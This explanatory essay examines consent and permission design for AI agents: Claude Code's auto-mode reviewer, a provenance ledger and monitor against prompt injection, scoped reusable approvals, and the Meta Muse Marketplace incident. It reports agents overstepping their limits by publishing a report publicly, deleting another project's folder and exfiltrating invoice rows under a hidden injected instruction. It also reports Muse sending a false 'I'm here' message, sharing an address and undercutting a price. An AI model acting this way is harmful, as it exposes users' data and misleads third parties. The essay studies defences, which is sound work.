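The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent's arguments to sway it. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

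Codex has a similar feature. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the limits on what the agent can do by itself stay the same. When the agent needs to go beyond them, the request goes to an AI reviewer instead of the user.

These reviewers still let some harmful actions through. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace human review of sensitive operations.

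### What the user has agreed to

Anthropic describes the reviewer as a substitute for a human approver, writing in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), that Claude makes permission decisions "on your behalf". People can validly let someone else decide for them, as some patients do when they rely on their doctor's judgement about a scribe. A user who reads how auto mode works and turns it on has consented to the arrangement. They have given standing permission for whatever the reviewer lets through, but have not agreed to any particular command.

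But many users never turn on auto mode themselves. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions extended this to its other plans. The first time a session starts this way, Claude Code shows a notice with a link to the documentation. People who had already chosen a different mode keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. A new user who skips the notice and starts typing has been shown a disclosure and given a default, but has not authorised anything.

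Other users switch to auto mode while answering a different question. Someone waiting for tests to run can choose "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves one harmless command and also hands decisions to auto mode for the rest of the session. Claude Code also offers auto mode when a user approves a plan. In both cases, the user is focused on the work and changes who decides as part of the answer.

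Once auto mode is on, the reviewer infers what the user has authorised from their messages. Anthropic instructs it to be strict. A user who writes "clean up my branches" has not authorised the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. If the reviewer blocks an action, the user can allow it in a message, but the message must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history, because the user has not named the branch. Approval normally covers only one action.

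A user can press "Yes" at an ordinary permission prompt without understanding the command, but these rules require the user to name the danger, which takes at least some understanding. In this narrow respect, the software collects better evidence of consent than the prompt it replaces.

The reviewer's mistakes are often about consent. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an earlier version had allowed and found that it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push. People acting for someone else make the same mistake, but they can ask what the person meant.

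### Gains, losses and taking permission back

If the testers' results are close to typical, most users lose little protection when software answers permission prompts for them. A prompt that people approve out of habit stops very few dangerous commands and does not produce valid consent. The software reviewer does not get tired or rush to meet a deadline. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

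Users also save time. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). These customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway.

Careful users lose the most from auto mode. Anthropic acknowledged in March that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action closely, because they replace their own judgement with software that sometimes makes mistakes. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, regardless of how closely users review actions.

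The reviewer also looks for harm, but users may mind actions that do none. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% of respondents would never let an agent into their email or other personal information, even though reading an email damages nothing. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. Auto mode would probably have allowed this if all the projects were in the working folder, because it allows most edits there without review.

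Claude Code asks for permission the first time it tries to read files elsewhere on the computer. The user's options include allowing all later reads of this kind and blocking them from then on. A user in the middle of a task may therefore make a lasting decision about their private files in a few seconds.

A user can withdraw permission by leaving auto mode with a keystroke or by telling the agent "don't push", after which the reviewer will block attempts to upload code. But Claude Code does not store that instruction as a rule, and in a long session it may lose the instruction when it condenses the conversation to save space. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule instead. Prompts at least let users refuse each time they are asked, even if they seldom do.

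Withdrawing consent does not undo what an agent has already done. In 40% of the cases where the 290 reports showed whether people could recover from the damage, they could not. Manual approval at least gives users a chance to prevent the loss of files. In auto mode, they may not know that the agent proposed the action until the files are gone, and the only approval on record comes from the company's software. A developer may then have to explain to an employer or client a loss caused by a decision they did not make.

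Users can keep some decisions for themselves by setting an "ask" rule, which makes Claude Code show a prompt for a chosen command, such as uploading code to a shared project, even in auto mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user who sees three such prompts a day would be less likely to answer them out of habit than one who sees a hundred. But testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so the few prompts users do see also have to make the danger clear.

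## Prompts that show consequences, and permissions that can be reused

Developers can improve permission prompts by adding detail to each one, so that a user who reads it can see the danger, or by asking less often, so that the user has some attention left. But fuller prompts take longer to read, and when an agent reuses an old approval, nobody considers the new action.

### A harmless request that breaks the user's rule

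Some dangerous actions look harmless even to a careful reader. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from one supplier contains hidden instructions to AI agents, an attack called prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the sending tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary prompt would give them no reason to refuse.

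Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request with earlier steps. Sending the file to a forbidden address would be a local violation, because the reviewer could recognise it from the address in the prompt.

Their remedy is the Cumulative Consent Ledger. While the agent works, a recorder that attackers are assumed unable to alter logs each action with the actual files and recipients. It ignores the agent's own account, which may be wrong if someone has misled the agent. Another component tracks where each file came from. Whenever the agent writes a file, the file inherits the ancestors of everything the agent used to make it:

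ancestors of new file ⊇ ancestors of input 1 ∪ ancestors of input 2 ∪ …

Renaming or converting the invoice rows therefore doesn't hide their origin.

Before an agent takes an action with outside effects, a monitor works out what the action would do in combination with the earlier steps and compares this with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown". The monitor has to check how the agent produced a file, not just which data it came from, because a file containing only totals also comes from the raw rows.

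The user then gets a prompt that quotes their own restriction at the top, followed by the file's history and the exact file and recipient. A statement just above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The user can open the logged events that the statement is based on. The prompt leaves out the monitor's verdict, so the user still has to notice that raw rows are not summary totals.

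### Four prompts and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues compared this prompt with three others, using 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Twenty people used each design, and everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, involving email, shared documents and purchasing. The log in the table contained the same facts as the ledger, but in time order.

| Prompt | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Youden's index | Comprehension score | Median time |
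|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Harmful approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger, which arranged the same facts differently. The second drop is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. People also answered about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, but the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

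People took twice as long with the ledger as with the short description, rated the work as much more demanding, and refused more harmless requests. If 5 of every 100 requests were harmful, users of the short description would stop about 2 of them and refuse 8 harmless ones. Users of the ledger would stop about 4 and refuse 13 harmless ones. Stopping those 2 extra harmful requests is worth refusing 5 more harmless ones if a harmful request sends a client's data to a stranger, but not if it adds a meeting to the wrong calendar.

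These results probably overstate how well all four prompts work. Half the requests were harmful, which gave people a reason to stay alert, and nobody answered enough requests to form much of a habit. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and a longer prompt contains more text for a bored user to skip.

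The ledger was also no better than the log when a violation passed through several intermediate files. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either design. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events, but a longer explanation would take longer to read.

### Whether the monitor should decide

The accuracy of the ledger's statement depends on the monitor, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without people. It raised an alert on 107 of 120 violations and returned "unknown" on six more. It wrongly flagged five of 120 matched harmless requests. Counting only the alerts, its index was 0.85, well above the 0.62 for people who used the ledger, although the test cases were different.

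If the monitor is better than the user at spotting violations, it seems odd to show the user its evidence but not its conclusion. When the researchers let the monitor block actions itself, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one small AI model and from 58 to 7 on another. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

But the monitor can only enforce restrictions that the user has stated, and it needs a complete record. When parts of the record were missing, it caught 64% of cumulative violations, down from 86%. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block the clear violations, send the "unknown" cases to the user, and name the missing evidence. That seems right for hurried users, because it saves their attention for requests that the software can't settle. But a confident, false statement on the screen could still mislead them, and nobody has yet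 tested whether people would catch one.

### Approvals with limits

Asking for permission less often means deciding which earlier permissions still apply. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI models to tools such as email and file search. With these tools, the user can often choose only "allow once" or "always allow". A user who chooses "always allow" for file search so that an agent can find a price list also allows it to search their tax records, because both searches use the same tool.

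*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which limits what each lasting approval covers. It describes every request by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does to it, such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier approval covers a new request only if the request stays within the approval's limits on all four.

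Suppose that a user has let the agent read ordinary files in a project's sales folder for its own use.

| Later request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read another price list in the folder | Runs without a prompt | Within the approval on all counts |
| Read a file in the user's home folder | Prompt | Different source |
| Email a price list to a customer | Prompt | Different destination |
| Read a file of passwords in the sales folder | Prompt | Sensitive data |
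| Delete a price list | Prompt | Different effect |

When ConLeash does ask for approval, users can approve access to one file, a folder or the whole project. Their choice becomes a rule for later requests. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients, and later approvals can't override them. Data labeled "sensitive" keeps that label when the agent copies or compresses it.

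A language model sorts each request into the four categories, and a fixed set of logical rules then makes the comparison. The sorting took 4.69 seconds per request, or nearly eight minutes for a hundred. The user doesn't have to watch, but the delay still matters to someone with a deadline. Li and colleagues expect that storing earlier results would remove most of it.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash on recorded tasks and compared it with ordinary "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons. ConLeash used earlier approvals to settle 41.9% of the agent's requests without a prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. In a questionnaire beforehand, only three said they read permission prompts carefully.

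People chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Li and colleagues take this as good for security, since each approval was narrow and the agent had to ask again before going beyond it. That is plausible, but participants also gave more than three times as many lasting approvals, and the researchers don't report how often they refused actions that went too far. The study also used recordings of other people's work, so a bad choice had no consequences for the participants.

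Researchers tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of requests, mostly written by an AI model. It let through 98.3% of the requests that earlier approvals covered and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond them. But the researchers decided the right answers by applying ConLeash's own definition of a limit, so these figures show how well the software follows its rules, not whether users would have wanted to be asked.

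The same reservation applies to 50 real sessions from six developers, where ConLeash flagged 278 of 291 requests that crossed a limit. Still, one session shows why the limits are useful. An agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Anthropic's auto mode allowed this, but ConLeash flagged it because the user had approved work only on the first project.

### Rules that users write in advance

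Users could also set permissions before the agent starts. In Yan's August 2026 study, a group of 35 people wrote their own rules before supervising the assistant through the same 18 actions. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. People who used rules took 129 seconds in total, including the time to write them, compared with 142 seconds for people who answered every prompt. That difference could easily be chance. The saving should grow over a longer period, because people write the rules only once.

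Protection got worse, with the group stopping 39.6% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% among people who approved every action individually. Its Youden's index was at most 0.40, even if it refused no useful actions, while the other two groups scored 0.54 and 0.51.

People mostly chose not to decide in advance, picking "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most of the excessive actions therefore led to prompts, and people approved 133 of those 199 actions (67%). People who had written no rules and answered every prompt approved 40% of the same kinds of action. Only 15 excessive actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

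It is unclear why rule-writers were so lenient. Those who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the people who still saw them were probably more relaxed about such actions to begin with. That can't fully explain it, because the group stopped fewer excessive actions even with the automatic blocks counted. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited more than half of the group after the others, without random assignment, but the gap was just as large among the rule-writers assigned at random.

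The rules about private information were the clearest missed chance. None of the day's tasks required the assistant to read private data, so "never" would not have blocked any of them, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 then let the assistant read private messages. They didn't know in advance what the tasks would be, though, and someone who forbids all access to private data may regret it when they need the assistant to find a hotel confirmation.

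Yan suggests that the interface warn people how many questions an "ask" rule will send them. After repeated approvals, it could also propose narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. Confirmation matters because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

Real tools would add errors that the study avoided by fixing the categories beforehand. In a separate test, Yan's software sorted tools into categories based on their descriptions. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have let through.

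### Predicting what the user would say

If people won't write decisive rules, software could infer them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with which apps. The researchers then built a predictor that uses a person's own earlier answers and those of people who answered similarly, as recommendation systems often do.

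The predictor matched people's choices 85.1% of the time, but software that always allowed sharing would have matched 69%, because 69% of the choices in the test were to share. The error rates are more informative than the overall match rate. The predictor wrongly allowed 15.2% of what people would have refused and wrongly refused 14.8% of what they would have allowed, which gives an index of 0.70.

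Wu and colleagues also tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. Participants could instead say yes or no with "ask me next time", and a little over half of the answers were of this kind. As in Yan's study, many people did not want to commit themselves, and no method can predict a settled preference that people don't have.

Software could act on its own when it is confident and ask the user otherwise. Confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered just 26% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the other 74%. This would save fewer prompts than ConLeash did.

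The predictor also made more mistakes where they matter most. It was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59% of the time about payment details, where it usually refused what people would have allowed. Some people were much harder to predict than others, and accuracy averaged 70% for the least predictable fifth of users. The predictor was right 49% of the time for one of them, who shared data freely about travel, health and the home but not about shopping, money or social life.

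Even a perfect predictor would copy its users' mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that an app needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on answers like these would go on sharing data that the app doesn't need.

### What both repairs together would cost

No study has combined fuller prompts with reused approvals. The illustration below gives a rough estimate of the result by combining separate studies with different people and tasks. The times and approval rates come from Hossain and colleagues, and the share of requests handled by reused approvals comes from Li and colleagues. In it, an agent makes 100 requests, 5 of them harmful.

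| Design | Prompts | Time | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 100 | 27 minutes | 2.8 of 5 |
| Ledger prompts | 100 | 55 minutes | 1.2 of 5 |
| Short prompts, with reuse that never covers a harmful request | 58 | 16 minutes | 2.8 of 5 |
| Ledger prompts, with reuse that never covers a harmful request | 58 | 32 minutes | 1.2 of 5 |
| Ledger prompts, with reuse that covers harmful requests as often as harmless ones | 58 | 32 minutes | 2.8 of 5 |

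Using prompts that show consequences together with reusable permissions takes about five minutes longer than answering a hundred short prompts, but the user stops one or two more of the five harmful actions. To take no longer than the short prompts, reused permissions would have to cover 51% of the requests. That may be achievable, because only about one request in five crossed a limit in the real sessions that Li and colleagues collected. At that rate, a hundred requests would need twenty ledger prompts, which would take about 11 minutes.

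The last row is worrying because it shows what happens if old approvals cover harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. About two of the five harmful requests then run without any prompt, and the benefit of the better prompts disappears. How well the limits on reuse match the danger therefore matters at least as much as what the prompts contain.

The totals in minutes are rough estimates. Multiplying a median by a hundred usually understates the total, because a few slow decisions raise the average above the median. On the other hand, the volunteers took 16 seconds on even the shortest prompt, while Yan's participants took about eight, and a programmer on a deadline would probably be faster still. For that programmer, the ledger would more than double the time spent on prompts, even with reuse. The 58 remaining requests would also tend to be unfamiliar and so take longer to judge.

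### When the context changes

Reusing permissions also undermines the ledger in the case Hossain and colleagues designed it for. If the user had approved sending project files to the auditor last month and the agent reused that approval, `report.csv` would go out without a prompt, so a better prompt wouldn't help. ConLeash would stop the email only if it treated the invoices as sensitive, which generally requires the user to have said so earlier.

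The four properties that ConLeash checks also leave out the purpose of an action. A developer might let an agent delete files in a project's output folder while clearing out old test results. A month later, the same folder might hold the only copy of a report for a client. The source, destination, sensitivity label and effect are unchanged, so the approval still applies. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of developers were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 82.2% were more likely to grant one in an isolated environment. Someone who gives a lasting approval in a test environment may not intend it for the live system.

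Approvals for sharing data have the same problem. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the answers that Wu and colleagues collected, finds that one person may approve sharing their location with one app and refuse it for another. A single rule for location data would be wrong for one of the apps. Detailed rules fit better but take longer to write, a tradeoff that also affects consent through a browser-wide signal.

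An expiry date on a reusable approval would limit the damage, but ConLeash can't yet handle an approval such as "allow for today". Ending an approval when the task ends would suit hurried users better than a permanent default, because they wouldn't have to remember to withdraw it. They would answer some of the same questions again the next week, when circumstances might have changed.

Withdrawing an approval by hand is often harder than giving it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for agents. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others turn a user's answers into lasting policy with no way to undo it.

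The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 mostly did better. But once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the access, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them. The user had to either uninstall the app or cut off access through the computer's operating system.

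Revoking a permission may also do less than the user expects. In *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, a user might let an agent read their calendar for October and later for the whole year. Deleting the October permission then changes nothing, because the later one still covers October. The user has to keep track of such overlaps, but someone who gave both approvals in the middle of other work is unlikely to remember the second. An agent could help by showing, next to each action that ran without a prompt, the earlier approval that allowed it, with a button to withdraw that approval and any others that cover the same action.

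## AI agents that deal with other people for a user

The permission prompts in coding agents mostly protect the user's own files. When an agent emails a stranger, phones a restaurant, buys something or signs up for a service, it also affects people who have not agreed to anything. The user is usually absent at that point, having given a general instruction hours or days earlier, before anyone knew what the other person would ask for.

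Millions of people now have an agent like this. Meta launched Muse for American adults on September 8, 2026. It can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf", according to a company post quoted in Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports Meta's figure of more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada after six weeks. OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, came out the same month on its more expensive plans. On December 2 they opened to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects.

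Meta says that users choose what its Muse agent can access, and that Muse checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase (Siew, 2026, *Meta Muse AI agent goes live in Singapore*). Meta also keeps passwords and payment methods hidden from the agent. But users can approve some actions in advance, and Muse then takes those actions without checking.

Michael and Roesner tried OpenAI's products before Dots existed. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. At the other extreme, ChatGPT's agent mode operates a remote browser, and they could not set any permissions for it.

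### A keyboard sale in Toronto

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, let Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a computer keyboard. He gave his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Muse could then answer buyers without asking him each time.

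*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives a timeline from a message Muse later sent Robb. A buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account said "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. Robb says he learned only afterwards that Muse had accepted a "lowball price", given out his address and arranged the visit. He told Muse never to agree to another pickup without checking with him.

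David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse was following instructions and "correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this. Sood (2026) pointed out at the time in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Robb's screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions.

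Robb went through the activity with Meta and found that his address was in a reply template, which "Allow Always" let Muse send. Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb complained that he had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or inviting someone over. He says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

Muse had permission to send the template, which contained the address, so the software applied the setting as Meta had designed it. But Robb thought he was approving answers to questions. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, Arntz (2026) warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its user to a meeting. Robb's approval determined which tool Muse could use but did not limit what its messages promised or who received them. Robb tests technology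 for a living, so if he misunderstood what he was approving, a person setting up Muse on a lunch break probably would too.

A clearer prompt would not have prevented Muse's other mistake. Robb had plainly stated his minimum price for another item, but Muse suggested he would take $100 less, according to KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, which carries an Associated Press report. Meta acknowledged the error.

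### Which decisions need the user back

An agent that asked the seller to approve every message would be little use for selling a keyboard. If a sale takes 15 messages and each approval takes eight seconds, roughly the pace in Yan's study, the seller spends two minutes on approvals and may as well write the replies. Most of those messages are harmless. The seller needs to approve only those that cannot be taken back or that lead someone else to rely on the seller.

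| Step in the sale | If it goes wrong | Ask the seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the item is available | A second message corrects it | No |
| Describe the item from the listing | A second message corrects it | No |
| Accept an offer above the minimum | The seller can usually still pull out, at some cost to their rating | No |
| Accept an offer below the minimum | The seller loses money or breaks a promise | Yes |
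| Give a buyer the exact address | The buyer keeps it | Yes |
| Agree on a time to meet | The buyer makes a wasted trip | Yes |
| Say that the seller is at home | The buyer waits for nobody | Yes |

One prompt can cover both the address and the meeting time, such as "Sam offers $60 and wants to collect at 9:15 tonight. Send him your address?" It takes about three and a half seconds to read and appears only when a buyer is serious. Someone selling thirty items would start to approve these prompts automatically, as coders do. Arntz's advice to use a public meeting place works better for them, because the agent then has no home address to give away.

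The seller may be asleep or in a meeting when the prompt arrives, so the default when they don't answer matters as much as the prompt's wording. The seller may lose a sale if the agent withholds the address, but a stranger may turn up unexpectedly at their door if the agent sends it. Robb said it could have been far worse at "someone more vulnerable's house".

### The person who agreed to nothing

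The buyer in Toronto stood outside for 23 minutes because of a false message. None of the reports mentions a notice telling him that software was answering him. The negative rating he left counted against Robb, not Meta.

An agent can affect people who never exchange messages with it. An agent with access to an inbox reads what friends, colleagues and doctors wrote to its user. According to Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Meta's 3.9 billion users could add to Muse's memory of their friends, family and contacts, including people who do not use Muse. Meta says Muse learns about users and the people they deal with from public information and "what you've chosen to share". The user therefore decides whether to share a friend's data, while the friend sees no prompt to refuse and has no consent to withdraw.

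European law gives the friend some protection. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so a user who connects an inbox to an agent is probably not breaking it. The exemption does not cover the company that runs the agent, which needs its own legal basis for handling the data. Article 14 also generally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, with an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. A company that receives millions of inboxes would have a strong incentive to rely on that exception.

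Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a multi-state investigation into unconfirmed reports that Muse profiled users and showed them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

### Whether an agent's click binds its user

American contract law covered software agents long before they could hold a conversation. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did, and has a similar rule for a program dealing with a person. Its official commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. Federal law adds the condition that the program's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Ontario, where Robb lives, also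 recognises contracts between a program and a person, so his buyer could at least have argued that they had a deal at the lowball price.

Terms of service are harder, because American courts usually ask whether a website gave reasonable notice of its terms and whether the user did something to accept them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company used a software robot to query a database daily, and the answers came with terms of use. A federal appeals court held the company to those terms because it knew about them, but the user of a personal agent may never learn that any terms existed.

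A user who tells an agent to "sign me up" has probably authorised it to accept ordinary terms, but a court might hesitate to say the same of a surprising one. Software takes seconds to read a privacy policy that takes a person ten minutes, so the agent could reduce this problem by accepting the routine terms and asking the user about the one that matters, such as "This renews at $40 a month. Continue?" The user would then know more than most people who click "accept" themselves.

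Under the GDPR, consent to cookies has to express the person's own wishes, so authority to complete a purchase isn't enough. When an agent searching for a kettle clicks "accept all" to clear a banner, the click doesn't show what the user wants. If the user has told the agent to refuse tracking everywhere, its click on "reject" does express a wish. No court seems to have ruled on either case. Until one does, an agent without instructions should reject cookies rather than just close the banner, since many American sites count closing it as acceptance.

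A website's owner may not want to deal with an agent. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, Constantin reports. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then paused the order. If higher courts accept the judge's reasoning, a user's consent will not be enough to let an agent into a service whose owner objects.

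### When an agent must say that it is an AI

The EU rule on chatbot notices protects a buyer as much as the agent's user, because both deal directly with the AI. If Muse answered a buyer in the EU, Meta would have to build the notice into the exchange, because it isn't obvious that a message from a real person's account comes from an AI.

A notice for a buyer could read, "I'm an AI agent acting for Matt. Reply 'person' to wait for him." This notice takes three seconds to read. It would also have given the buyer reason to doubt the message "Yep I'm here!", because an AI agent can't be physically at the front door.

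California's bot law, passed in 2018, is much narrower. It bans using a bot online to intentionally mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a sale. The law covers only accounts whose activity is all or nearly all automated, so an ordinary account that Muse answers for one day probably falls outside it.

Phone calls have stricter rules in the United States, mainly because of robocalls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Using one to call a mobile or home phone generally requires the called person's prior consent, and the message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it. The identification does not have to mention AI, but in August 2024 the FCC proposed a separate rule that would require callers to disclose it. The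 consent requirement mostly does not cover business landlines, so an agent may need permission to call a private seller's mobile but not to book a table through a restaurant's landline.

The FCC's reading is also open to challenge, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the agency's interpretation of the act. If the agent transcribes the call, laws that require everyone's consent to recording may also apply. Meta has been testing having people place calls for Muse, which would avoid the artificial-voice rule but let another person hear the user's business.

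### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

A company that deploys a chatbot generally cannot blame the chatbot. In the bereavement discount case, the tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada had chosen the bot and could correct it, whereas someone who installs Muse did not build it and has little control over how it works.

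*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is closer to Robb's pricing error. Trading programs had swapped cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the court held that the platform should not have reversed the trades. To decide whether one side had exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmers had known, because the programs always gave the same response to the same input. That approach is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody at Meta wrote an instruction to take $100 off Robb's minimum.

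Under the American rule on errors, someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another person's program can cancel the deal if the program gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly. A buyer who typed $600 instead of $60 could use this rule, but a user whose own agent offered the wrong price could not. That user would have to rely on general contract law or a claim against the company that provides the agent. Meta warns in its help pages that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", which would help Meta in such a dispute.

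Jenkins and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software can be a product whose maker is liable even when not at fault. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. If Robb had been in the EU, neither the bad price nor the shared address alone would have been covered.

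The duties that do apply are split among companies by role. A single agent may combine one company's model, another's software for running tasks, and several outside services. Jenkins and colleagues argue that whoever is meant to oversee an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. Robb had authority over his account but learned nothing until the buyer had left, so he could not use his power to intervene. Meta decided what "Allow Always" covered and when Muse would report back. It seems fairer for the user to answer only for consequences that a reasonable user would have expected from the setting, and for the company to answer for the rest.

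### Taking permission back from everyone who has it

Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. This limited what Muse could do next, but the buyer still knew where he lived.

Agents can also take in a lot of data before the user reconsiders sharing it. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says that an agent with access to a credit card account takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. OpenAI's users can stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. They can also ask OpenAI to delete personal information, though their rights vary by place. Muse's users can delete their message history and some other information.

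The problem grows with each additional agent. Suppose Robb had sold the keyboard by post, and Muse had passed his address to a courier company's agent, which gave it to a driver's app. An instruction to Muse to stop would not automatically reach the courier or the driver. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that erases personal data must tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That could reach the courier company, but not a private buyer who has the address on his phone.

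Engineers have proposed ways to make limits travel with the permission. Each agent in the chain should get no more than the one before it, for no longer:

courier's limits ⊆ Muse's limits ⊆ user's limits

courier's expiry ≤ Muse's expiry ≤ user's expiry

*Macaroons* (2014), by Birgisson and colleagues at Google, shows how to enforce this without trusting the agents. A macaroon is a digital pass that carries its own restrictions. The service that issues it holds a secret key and uses a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

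tag 1 = H(secret key, pass number)

tag 2 = H(tag 1, "keyboard listing only")

tag 3 = H(tag 2, "expires Sunday at 18:00")

The agent passes on the written restrictions and the last tag. When someone presents the pass, the service recomputes the chain and checks that its last tag matches the one presented. The courier's agent could add another restriction by computing a fourth tag, but it could not remove the Sunday deadline, because that would require tag 2, which it never received.

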